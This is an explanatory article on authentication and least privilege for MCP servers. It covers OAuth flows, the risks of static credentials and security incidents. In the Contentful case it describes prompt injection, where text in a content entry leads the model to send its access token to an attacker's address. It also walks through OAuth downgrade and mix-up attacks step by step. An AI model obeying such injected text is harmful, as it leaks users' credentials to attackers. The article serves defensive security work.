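# Authentication, Per-User Credentials and Least Privilege for AI Agents Using MCP Servers

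## What is an MCP server, and whose permissions does it use?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and data, such as files, databases, mail and code repositories. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation has since taken it over. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in the protocol's format, so any AI application that supports the protocol can use them without custom code for each pairing. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The project's release post for the 2026-07-28 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The Agentic AI Foundation describes that revision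 as the latest version.

Most of these tools access things that belong to someone. When an assistant opens a spreadsheet through an MCP server, it must use an account that has permission to open that file. The account might belong to the employee who typed the request, to the server itself, or to an administrator whose key was pasted into a configuration file. The employee gets the same spreadsheet in all three cases, but the range of other things the assistant could have opened varies widely.

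### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces output. To open a file, it has to emit a structured request for another program to open it. MCP standardises that request and how it reaches the other program. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* describes three components. The host is the AI application that the person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. The host runs one or more clients, which handle the protocol, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server offers the tools and carries out the calls. The full conversation stays with the host, which also enforces consent and security policy. A server is supposed to receive only the context it needs, and nothing from other servers.

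Take Ana, who works in finance. Her company's AI assistant is the host, and one of its clients connects to a document server at `https://docs.example.com/mcp`. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the names, descriptions and input formats of its tools, say `read_document` and `edit_document`. Ana asks for a summary of the third-quarter budget. The host gives the model her question together with the tool list, and the model outputs a choice: `read_document`, with the path of the budget file. The client sends that choice to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server fetches the file and returns its text, from which the model writes the summary. Over the network the call looks roughly like this (without some required metadata):

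```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <Ana's access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_document

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_document",
            "arguments": {"path": "finance/q3-budget.xlsx"}}}
```

Ana never named the tool or the path. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this design "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and invokes tools by itself, based on the context and the user's prompt. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The server and the services behind it must therefore enforce any firm limit on what a call can do, using checks outside the model.

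### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. *stdio* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines a transport in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The server has one user, and no network separates it from the client. The subprocess usually runs under the same operating-system account as the host, so a local file server on Ana's laptop can open whatever Ana's login can open unless somebody restricts it. The NSA advises explicitly denying a server process access to any files or internal networks it doesn't need.

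A remote server is an independent process at a web address, and many clients can use it at once. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies that the client sends every message as a separate HTTP POST to a single address. The protocol has had no sessions since the July 2026 revision, so every request must include proof of who is calling. The document server is remote. Ana, her colleagues and people in other departments all use the same process, so the server has to tell them apart.

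A "local" server runs on the user's own machine, but the data it works with may be elsewhere. For example, a server on Ana's laptop may do nothing but call a mail service over the internet. An HTTP server can also run on the user's machine, and the specification recommends that it then accept connections only from that machine. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the messages mean the same on either transport. The authorization rules, however, depend on the transport.

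### Authentication, authorization and the four OAuth roles

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. A credential is what a caller presents as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, an API key or a signed token. MCP requests carry a field with the client's name and version, but the client software supplies it without proof, and it doesn't identify Ana.

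For remote servers MCP relies on OAuth, the standard by which a user lets an application use a service on their behalf without giving it their password. OAuth assigns four roles, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* maps them onto MCP:

- The resource owner can grant access to the protected data. Here that is Ana.
- The client wants the access. This is the MCP client in her assistant.
- The resource server accepts tokens and serves the protected data. This is the MCP server.
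- The authorization server logs Ana in, records her consent and issues tokens. The company that runs the MCP server may run this too, or leave it to a separate service.

Curity's *OAuth 2.1* describes a sequence in which the resource owner gives the client a grant, the client exchanges the grant at the authorization server for an access token, and the client then sends the token with each request. An access token is a credential, preferably short-lived. It has scopes attached, which are named permissions such as `files:read` or `files:write`. The MCP server returns HTTP error 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and 403 if the token is valid but its scopes are insufficient.

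Calling Ana the "owner" is imprecise, because the company owns the finance files and she can pass on only the access it has given her.

Least privilege, a term used throughout the guidance, is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present job needs. Microsoft's documentation for Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data, gives the example of an app that displays the signed-in user's profile. The app needs the `User.Read` permission. It would work just as well with `User.ReadWrite`, but would be over-privileged because it doesn't need to change the profile.

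Authorization is optional in MCP, and the Model Context Protocol authorization specification covers only HTTP. An HTTP implementation that supports authorization should follow the specification. A stdio server should not follow it, and should instead take its credentials (often a long-lived API key) from the environment, meaning the variables and settings present when the host launches it. The previous revision contains the same three provisions, so the large rewrite of July 2026 did not change them.

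The NSA objected to this looseness in a May 2026 paper. It notes that the protocol lets each implementer decide whether to tie a session to an identity, that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with a login often don't distinguish between permission to read a record and permission to delete it. The July revision has since removed those sessions, but the underlying complaint still applies. The tools page requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but doesn't define "proper". A weather server may not need a login, but a server that handles Ana's finance files obviously does.

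### Three arrangements

Suppose the document server keeps no files itself. It calls the company's document store, which holds the files and the list of who may open them. The store is then an upstream service, meaning a service that an MCP server calls to do its work. The checks the store can make and the entries in its log depend on the credential that the MCP server presents.

The server may use its own account, such as `docs-mcp`. Every request then reaches the store as `docs-mcp`, whether Ana or an intern made it, and the store can apply only that account's permissions. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) allows an application to obtain access on its own behalf as well as on behalf of a resource owner. Using the server's own account suits jobs with no user present, and Microsoft names automation and backup as typical cases. It also does little harm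 where everybody may see the same data, such as a staff handbook. For finance files, the MCP server itself would have to determine which users may see which data.

The server may instead use one existing account for everybody, typically a team login or the account of the administrator who set it up. The store's checks still can't distinguish between users, and its log is worse because it attributes every action to a particular person who usually had nothing to do with it. Such accounts also tend to have broader access than `docs-mcp`, which an operator can limit to one folder, and an administrator's account has all of the administrator's permissions.

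The server can instead act with each user's authority. It presents a credential issued for Ana when she makes a request, and one issued for her colleague when the colleague does. The store can then apply its own access list to the right person and log the right name. The company doesn't have to copy its permissions into the MCP server, where the copy would soon stop matching the original.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) largely overlooks the last arrangement. It describes backend systems as authenticating requests solely by the MCP server's identity, with no view of the agent behind a call. That is accurate for the first two arrangements but too broad for MCP as a whole, since nothing in the protocol stops a server from holding a separate upstream credential for each user.

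Their paper is more useful on how servers handle incoming calls. Some of the servers they examined check nothing. Many authorize once, store the result and reuse it for whoever calls next. A smaller number tie the authorization to the caller, and only in those does a per-user credential protect Ana. If a server stores her credential and also uses it for other people's calls, the credential works as a shared account under her name.

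### The ceiling rule

When an agent acts with a user's authority, a simple rule fixes the most it can do. Treat every permission as a pair of an action and a file, such as (read, Q3 budget). Let *U* be the set of pairs that the user may carry out, *S* the set that the scopes granted to the client cover, and *P* the set that the policy of the organisation or the server allows. The agent's effective permissions *E* are the intersection:

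*E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *P*

A pair is in *E* only if it is in all three sets, so a scope can never add to what the user may do. Even if the client held every scope, *E* would be *U* ∩ *P*, which is at most what Ana could do by hand.

According to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an app acting for a user can do only what both the app and the user have permission to do. Even if an app has permission to update every profile in an organisation, an ordinary employee running it cannot edit a colleague's profile. Scope names can mislead, because Microsoft explains that an app using `Files.Read.All` on behalf of a user can read only the files that user can already open. If the same permission is granted to the app itself, with no user signed in, the app can read any file in the organisation. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* has the same rule that scopes limit a token and add nothing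 to the user's own access.

Policy can only reduce the resulting permissions further. For example, Microsoft prevents anyone from granting certain high-risk Graph permissions to its agent identities.

Suppose the store holds 2,000 files and the company has no special policy for agents. Ana may read 40 finance files and edit the 12 of them that belong to her team, so *U* holds 52 pairs, 40 for reading and 12 for editing. With `files:read` alone, her assistant may read the 40 files and edit none. Adding `files:write` lets it edit the 12 as well, but no further scope for reading or editing would let it read or edit any more files.

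If the MCP server calls the store as an administrator, the store receives nothing that identifies Ana. The administrator's permissions replace *U*, so the ceiling rises to match them.

| Account that the store sees | Scopes that the MCP server enforces | Files the assistant can read | Files it can edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | `files:read` | 40 | 0 |
| Ana | `files:read`, `files:write` | 40 | 12 |
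| Administrator | `files:read` | 2,000 | 0 |
| Administrator | none | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the third row, Ana's assistant can read 1,960 files that she cannot. This is easy to miss because she logged in, her token was genuine, and the server enforced its scope correctly. A scope like `files:read` restricts the kind of action but not whose files it applies to, and that second limit came entirely from *U*.

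The Model Context Protocol also allows a server to shorten its tool list to match the caller's scopes, so that with `files:read` the model would never see `edit_document`. This avoids some calls that would be refused, but the server still has to check every call, since a client can request a tool that was never on its list. A shorter list wouldn't help with the 1,960 files either, because it would rightly still include `read_document`. The server could look up Ana's 40 files itself before each use of the administrator's account, but only that code would then enforce her limits, because the store would accept any request that got past it.

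## What is wrong with hard-coded and shared credentials?

When an MCP server uses an administrator's account, it usually holds an API key or a personal access token. Both are static credentials, long strings of characters that stay the same for months or years and work for anyone with a copy. A credential is hard-coded if somebody has written it directly into program code or a configuration file. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) estimated that just over half of open-source MCP servers rely on static credentials.

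### From the settings page to the backup

Companies use Contentful to write and store the content of their websites. Suppose Ben, a developer, wants his coding assistant to edit the company's site through Contentful's local MCP server. He needs a personal access token. According to Contentful's *Access tokens*, the service displays the token only once, so Ben has to copy it somewhere. The token inherits the access rights of his account, so if he works in six "spaces", Contentful's term for separate bodies of content, the token works in all six. He must choose either read-only or read-and-write access. Setting an expiry time is optional, and without one the token never expires.

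Ben then pastes the token into his code editor's configuration file. The relevant part of the template in Contentful's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* looks like this:

```
"env": {
  "CONTENTFUL_MANAGEMENT_ACCESS_TOKEN": "<Ben's token>",
  "SPACE_ID": "<marketing site>"
}
```

The editor launches the server and passes it both values as environment variables. `SPACE_ID` sets a default space but doesn't restrict access, because every tool call includes its own space identifier and can target any space the token can reach.

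Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, stdio servers take their credentials from the environment, but the rules don't specify how the credentials get there. In practice, they often come from a plain-text file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that the configuration file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, had permissions on macOS that let every account on the computer read it. Another account would also need access to the folders containing the file, so those permissions don't always expose the key. Malware running under Ben's own account already has that access.

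The token can also end up in a log. Some users type a key into the chat and rely on the model to pass it to the server. The host may then save the whole conversation. Trail of Bits found that the code editors Cursor and Windsurf stored such logs in files that every account could read. A community-built server for the design tool Figma accepted a token through a tool call and then wrote it to a configuration file, which left copies in both the chat log and that file. Backup software may upload any of these files to cloud storage, where a copy can survive after Ben deletes the original.

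Teams often keep configuration files in the same repository as their code, so that everybody has the same setup. Once Ben commits the file, the token stays in the repository's history even if someone later deletes the line. The security company GitGuardian, which scans code for such secrets, found at least one hard-coded secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The company suggests that developers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to see the code. It also blames official setup guides, several of which show keys inside the configuration file or on the command line.

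GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware campaign stole from 6,943 machines, including developers' computers and build servers. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build servers, so that average may not describe a laptop like Ben's very well.

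### How many keys leak?

*Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports a 2025 study in which the security company Trend Micro analysed the source code, documentation and usage patterns of 19,402 MCP servers. For 9,294 of the servers (48%), they found a recommendation to pass secrets through a `.env` file, a plain-text list of environment variables that a program loads when it starts. They describe the alternative as writing the credentials into a plain-text JSON file, and consider both methods unsafe because each puts many secrets in one place.

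The 48% is the share of published servers that give this advice, so a server that nobody installs counts as much as a popular one. A user who follows the advice may still keep the file private. Oliveira and Fiser also don't explain how they excluded copies and tutorial projects. That could matter, since about 30% of the repositories that Skverer collected were not real MCP servers.

In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when the company tested them. The true share of working secrets is probably higher, because the company has no automatic test for many types of secret. GitGuardian doesn't report how many MCP configuration files contained no secrets, so nobody can work out from this count what share of MCP users leak a key. The company also found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits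 that year, so those in recognisable MCP files amount to roughly 0.1% of that total.

The harm also varies a lot with the type of key. GitGuardian reports that 19.2% of the working secrets were Google API keys, 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, and 34% were keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave, which provide web search or web scraping. A thief with a search key can mostly run up the owner's bill. A connection string typically contains a database's address, user name and password, so it may expose all the customer records in the database.

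### Why a shared key is hard to withdraw

Owners often fail to revoke a key even after it leaks publicly. When GitGuardian retested leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. A one-hour access token would have expired long before either test.

Ben's token also covers everything his account can reach, though he only wanted help with one website. Some services have offered no narrower option. Storyblok, a content service, gave every personal access token for its management interface full rights until the release described in its *Scoped Personal Access Tokens*.

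If Ben shares his configuration file with eleven colleagues, all of their tool calls use his token and run under his account. A remote server can give many more people this kind of access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44895* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a GitLab MCP server that held its operator's personal access token and required no credential from callers. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could act with the operator's token.

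If one of the eleven colleagues loses a laptop, Ben has to withdraw the token, and all twelve assistants lose access. GitLab's *Personal access tokens* describes the same effect for its code-hosting service. Rotating a token (replacing it with a new one that has the same permissions) immediately disables the old one, and every tool that relies on it stops working until somebody updates it. At eight copies per machine, Ben's team would have 96 copies to find. Copies in build systems and container images are even harder to trace, and GitGuardian reports that many teams choose to do nothing to avoid breaking anything. Sharing a key therefore makes a leak more likely and people more reluctant to respond to it.

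### The hosting service Smithery

Smithery is a registry that also hosts MCP servers. Developers submit their code, Smithery builds and runs it, and users connect over the internet. In June 2025, GitGuardian researchers found that Smithery did not properly check one build setting, so a submitted project could read files outside its own folder. GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes what happened next.

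One of those files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the hosted servers. Smithery's build system used the token to store finished server packages, but Fly.io uses the same type of token for storing packages and controlling machines, and this one allowed both. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted MCP servers and some of which belonged to Smithery's own infrastructure. The researchers could run commands on these machines with full administrator rights.

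They then recorded the incoming traffic of one hosted server and found a customer's key for the Brave search service in a request. They conclude that an attacker could have collected the keys of thousands of customers in the same way. They captured traffic on only one server, but the token also worked on the others, so the conclusion seems reasonable.

Smithery replaced the token within a day of the report and completed its fix the day after. The researchers found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Losing a token restricted to storing packages would still have been serious, but it wouldn't have let an attacker run commands on live servers. The customers' static keys were a separate danger because stolen copies would have kept working after Smithery fixed the flaw, until each customer replaced them.

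GitGuardian argues that OAuth would have reduced the damage, since its tokens can grant narrower access and expire sooner, but doesn't regard it as a complete defence. In another 2025 attack, thieves stole the OAuth secrets that the sales-software company Salesloft held for its customers. Any service that stores many customers' credentials is an attractive target, whether or not those credentials use OAuth.

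### Contentful's misdirected token

In the second case, an attacker needed no access to Ben's files. *CVE-2026-53957* (Hatagale, 2026) describes a flaw in two tools on Contentful's local MCP server that export and import whole spaces. Both tools let the model supply a network address as an argument. The server then sent its requests to that address, and GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) confirms that the server attached its personal access token to every one. The server's other tools all use a fixed address from the configuration.

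An attacker therefore only had to get the model to call one of these tools with the attacker's address. The attacker could do this through prompt injection, by placing text in a Contentful entry so that the model reads it and mistakes it for instructions. The two tools are off by default, but the model can switch them on with another tool call, so the default offers little protection. Hatagale gives the flaw a severity of 7.7 out of 10. Version 1.7.19 fixes it by discarding any address the model supplies.

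The damage would have depended on the permissions and expiry date Ben chose when he created the token. If the token had read-and-write access and no expiry date, the attacker could have edited all six spaces until somebody noticed. A read-only token that expired after eight hours would have exposed the same content only until then and allowed no edits. Storing the token more securely on Ben's laptop would not have helped, because the server had loaded it legitimately and sent it out itself.

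Other servers had similar flaws in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-14869* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, reports that HashiCorp's server for the infrastructure tool Terraform could send its token to an address chosen by a remote client that had not logged in. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-24* (2026) reports that a connected client could also redirect the token of the company's server for Consul, another infrastructure tool. GitLab describes a flaw in the server of Apify, a web-automation company, that could let the publisher of a malicious tool receive the user's token. The general defence is to set the address to which a credential may go in the server's own configuration, and never attach the credential to any other request.

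### Remedies and their limits

A secret store, or vault, keeps credentials encrypted and releases them only to approved programs. Skverer presents a small program that fetches a key from the store, launches the MCP server and passes it the key as an environment variable. The key is no longer in a configuration file, so it cannot leak through a repository or a backup of that file. Skverer acknowledges that the key still grants the same access and remains valid for as long as before. If twelve people use one key from the store, they are also still sharing it.

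On a personal computer, the operating system's keychain does a similar job without a separate service. Trail of Bits prefers it even to a plain-text file that only the owner can read. GitHub's command-line tool uses the keychain by default, but Oliveira and Fiser found no way to refer to a key stored there from Claude Desktop's configuration. They wrote a script that reads the key from the keychain and starts the server with it. Malware running under the user's account may be able to run the same script.

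Both methods end with the key in the running server's environment. Oliveira and Fiser recommend keeping secrets out of the environment whenever possible, although their own script puts them there. In Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access*, researchers examined a community-built server with more than 200,000 downloads. One of its tools could read any file on the machine, and callers didn't have to log in. The researchers used this tool to read the running server's environment and take the GitLab token. A vault would not have prevented this. TrendAI's *MCP Security Network Exposed Servers Are Backdoors to Your Private Data* notes that an attacker can also extract a loaded credential from a program's memory.

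Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy works, but some programs can do a lot of damage with one in an hour. The user's software also needs a way to get the next credential, either through another login or with a longer-lived secret that it must protect.

Cloud providers can issue an identity to a running program, so nobody has to store a key. The operator assigns permissions to a virtual machine, and a program on that machine requests temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. However, GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes an MCP server whose page-fetching tool accepted any address, including that internal one. A caller could use the tool to fetch the credentials and read them in its reply. The identity also belongs to the program, so requests to an upstream service still don't show whether Ana or Ben made them.

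Regular rotation limits how long a leaked key works, provided that somebody can find every place that uses it. A secret store makes this easier because the new key goes in only one place. An MCP server that received the old key at launch normally keeps it until the server restarts, so the operator also has to plan for the restart.

A separate read-only key for each user solves more of Ben's problems than better storage does. Contentful would apply each colleague's own permissions, and a lost laptop would interrupt only one person's work. Administrators can also list all the tokens in the organisation and see when each was last used, which helps them spot forgotten ones. But twelve people would have to create, store and renew twelve keys by hand, plus another twelve for each additional service, and a read-only key can still expose everything its owner can read.

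### The case for local servers

Smithery's customers had to trust one company with their keys. A server on the user's own machine can avoid this because it needs only that user's credentials. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* describes MCP servers that Pan, Chard and colleagues (2025) built for Globus, a service researchers use to move data and run programs on remote computers. The team chose local servers for the more practical reason that Globus already uses OAuth and a single workflow could involve supercomputers at two separate institutions.

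Pan and colleagues found hosted servers awkward to combine with these logins. A hosted server would have to pass tokens securely, renew them, and send the user back to log in whenever a task needed another permission. The team instead ran the servers in each user's trusted environment. A component on the user's side handled the login and requested further permissions as needed. Each user therefore acted under their own identity, and the team didn't have to keep sessions on a remote server synchronized with the login service.

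The team reported its experience in August 2025 and didn't compare the security of the two designs. The protocol has since dropped its own sessions, which may remove part of the difficulty, but a hosted server still has to store and renew tokens for many people.

A local server doesn't need a static key. The Globus servers were local and used a login, whereas Contentful's local server uses a personal access token. A local login isn't always safe either. OSV's *CVE-2026-55837* (2026) describes a local login helper for the data tool dbt that exposed the user's tokens at a web address on the machine without checking who requested them. The flaw affected versions before 1.20.0.

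### When is a static key defensible?

Some upstream services offer only static tokens. Even where OAuth is available, Notion's *Personal access tokens* recommends static tokens for scripts and tools that one person runs in their own workspace and that should act with that person's permissions. Contentful recommends its token-based local server for development, scripting and automated builds, and its remote server, where each user logs in, for everyday use across teams.

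A static key is reasonable when it serves one person or one automated job, has narrow permissions and an expiry date, and is stored in a keychain or secret store. Its owner should be able to replace it within minutes without interrupting anyone else. A web-search key with a spending limit easily meets this standard. An administrator's database key behind a shared server fails it even when stored in a good vault, because the key has broad permissions and serves many people.

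## How does a client obtain a token for one user and one server?

Ana has never used the document server before, and her assistant has no key for it. Under the protocol's July 2026 rules, her assistant finds the company's login service, opens it in her browser, and receives an access token that works for her account, on this one server, for a limited time. She doesn't have to create a key and paste it anywhere. OAuth logins have worked this way for years, but usually between programs that a developer connected in advance. An MCP client may be connecting to both the server and its login service for the first time, so it has to check more of what they send.

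### Finding the login service

The client starts with an ordinary request that carries no token. The document server refuses it:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://docs.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="files:read"
```

The `scope` field names the permission that the request needs. The `resource_metadata` field gives the address of a small file about the server. RFC 9728 defines the file's format. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes internet standards.) The client fetches the file:

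```
GET /.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"resource": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
 "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.com"],
 "scopes_supported": ["files:read"]}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the file to list at least one authorization server. If the 401 reply doesn't include the file's address, the client tries the standard location that includes the server's path, then the one at the root of the site.

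RFC 9728 forbids the client from using the file unless `resource` matches the address it is connecting to. Otherwise, a malicious server at `evil.example` could publish a file that lists `https://docs.example.com/mcp` as its resource. The client would obtain a genuine token for the document server and send it to the malicious server, which could use the token to read Ana's files.

Next the client fetches a similar file from the authorization server:

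```
GET /.well-known/oauth-authorization-server HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"issuer": "https://login.example.com",
 "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example.com/authorize",
 "token_endpoint": "https://login.example.com/token",
 "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
 "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true}
```

The `issuer` is the authorization server's official name, written as a web address. It must be identical to the address the client used to work out the file's location. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a file at `attacker.example` that names `https://honest.example` as its issuer. The client must reject this file. The client records the issuer because it will need it again after the login.

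Ana's assistant also needs a client ID, which identifies the application to the authorization server. In this example, it already has one, and that ID is a web address.

### The browser login

After Ana logs in, the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a short-lived string that the assistant exchanges for a token. Another program on her laptop might intercept the code by listening at the return address, or the address, which contains the code, might end up in a log. Whoever has the code could try to exchange it before the assistant does.

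PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless by itself. The client generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes a challenge from it:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a hash function. Anybody can compute the hash of a given verifier, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the verifier. BASE64URL writes the 32 bytes of the hash as 43 characters that are safe in a web address. RFC 7636, which defines PKCE, gives this example:

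```
verifier:  dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
challenge: E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

A real client generates a new verifier for every login. It keeps the verifier to itself and opens Ana's browser at an address that contains the challenge (with line breaks added here):

```
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
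  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2Flocalhost%3A3000%2Fcallback
  &scope=files%3Aread
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fdocs.example.com%2Fmcp
  &state=k7Qm2xVd9s
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

Ana logs in as usual and agrees that the assistant may read her files. The authorization server stores the challenge alongside the new code and redirects her browser:

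```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://localhost:3000/callback
  ?code=SplxlOBeZQQYbYS6WxSbIA
  &state=k7Qm2xVd9s
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example.com
```

Two of these fields stop attacks on the redirect. The authorization server must check that `redirect_uri` exactly matches an address registered for the application, so an attacker can't have the code sent to another website. The client generates `state` at random and discards any response with a different value, which stops an attacker from tricking Ana's browser into delivering a code from the attacker's own login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the first check but only recommends the second.

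The client now exchanges the code, and reveals the verifier for the first time:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=SplxlOBeZQQYbYS6WxSbIA
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fdocs.example.com%2Fmcp
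```

The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the stored challenge. A program that intercepts the redirect gets the authorization code but not the verifier, and reading the authorization request as well would give it only the challenge. This hashed method is called `S256`. PKCE also has a `plain` method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so a program that reads both the request and the redirect can complete the exchange. MCP clients must use `S256` whenever they technically can.

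```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{"access_token": "<Ana's access token>",
 "token_type": "Bearer",
 "expires_in": 3600,
 "refresh_token": "<Ana's refresh token>",
 "scope": "files:read"}
```

Finally the client repeats its original request, this time with the token:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <Ana's access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
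Mcp-Method: tools/list
```

The client must not put the token in the web address, because browsers and servers routinely save addresses in histories and logs. Developers shouldn't copy the sample request in the protocol's authorization specification. It uses GET, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the GET endpoint among the features that the July revision replaced.

### How an attacker can switch PKCE off

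Some authorization servers support PKCE but also accept logins without it. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth, RFC 9700, describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. Ana starts a login, and her assistant waits for a code.
2. The attacker starts a separate login to the same application on the attacker's own computer, and deletes `code_challenge` from the address before the browser sends it.
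3. The authorization server treats this as a login without PKCE and issues a code with no challenge attached.
4. The attacker gets Ana's browser to deliver that code to her assistant, for example through a link.
5. The assistant sends the code with Ana's verifier. The server has no challenge to compare it with, so it ignores the verifier and issues a token.

The token belongs to the attacker's account, so Ana's assistant is now connected to that account without her noticing. If she asks the assistant to save a budget, the attacker can read the file.

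The authorization server can prevent this by requiring PKCE, or by rejecting a verifier sent with a code that has no challenge. OAuth 2.1, which MCP requires, makes authorization servers enforce PKCE with one narrow exception, so the attack works only on a server that doesn't comply with the standard. MCP clients must refuse to log in if the server's metadata lacks `code_challenge_methods_supported`, but a vulnerable server would list that field too, because it only shows that the server supports PKCE. A client that checks `state` would stop the attack at step 4, since the attacker doesn't know the value in Ana's login. This seems a good reason to treat the recommended `state` check as a requirement.

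### Why the client names the server twice

The client includes the `resource` parameter, defined in RFC 8707, in both the login address and the token request. This parameter identifies the MCP server the client wants the token for, and the authorization server should record it in the token as the audience.

Ana's company might use one login service for documents, mail and payroll. The document server receives her token with every call. If the payroll server accepted the same token, anyone who took over the document server could use the token to look up her salary. An audience in the token identifies the server it is meant for, so the payroll server can check that and reject the token.

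Clients must send the `resource` parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, in which case it has no effect. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes an OAuth proxy in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, that ignored the parameter. The proxy issued every token for the same base address, set in its configuration, so a token meant for one server could work at another.

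An audience can also be too general. The MCP Registry is software for publishing lists of MCP servers, and organisations can run their own copies. Before version 1.7.6, every copy accepted the same audience, `mcp-registry`. According to Lutra Security's *GitHub OIDC tokens replayable across registry deployments due to shared audience* (2026), somebody could therefore reuse a publisher's token from one registry at another. MCP avoids this by using the server's full web address as the audience, and recommends the most specific address available. If two servers share a host name, the address has to include the path.

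### The returned issuer and the Python SDK flaw

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a single MCP client may deal with many servers, each with its own authorization server. The client learns about these authorization servers from the MCP servers, some of which may be malicious.

Suppose an attacker attempts a mix-up attack on Ana, who has added a free translation server that the attacker runs at `evil.example`. This server names an authorization server that the attacker also runs. When Ana's assistant opens the authorization server's login page, the page immediately redirects her browser to her company's real login service, with the assistant's client ID and PKCE challenge. Ana logs in there, and the real service sends a code to her assistant. The assistant sends the code to the attacker's server because it started the login there. The attacker then exchanges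 the code at the real service for a token to Ana's account.

PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the assistant sends the attacker the verifier together with the code. The draft version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* adds that the `resource` parameter doesn't help either if the attacker's server handles the request first. That server can replace the parameter's value before forwarding the browser.

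RFC 9207 provides the missing check. The real service adds its own name to the response as `iss`, and the client compares this with the issuer it recorded before the login. Here the two differ, so the client stops before sending anything. The two must match exactly, including any trailing slash. The July revision introduced this requirement for MCP clients.

An attacker could try to get around the check by putting the real service's name in the false metadata. The `iss` value would then match, so the client has to catch the deception earlier, when it compares the metadata with the address it came from:

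| Issuer named in the attacker's metadata | Check of the metadata | Check of `iss` after the login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `https://evil.example` | Passes | Fails, and the client stops |
| `https://login.example.com` | Fails, and the client stops | Would have passed |

The client therefore needs both checks. Authorization servers are encouraged but not required to send `iss`, and if the real service leaves it out, the attack in the first row succeeds. A client rejects a response without `iss` only when the metadata lists support for it, and in this attack the attacker wrote the metadata, so it can omit that support. A future revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make `iss` mandatory.

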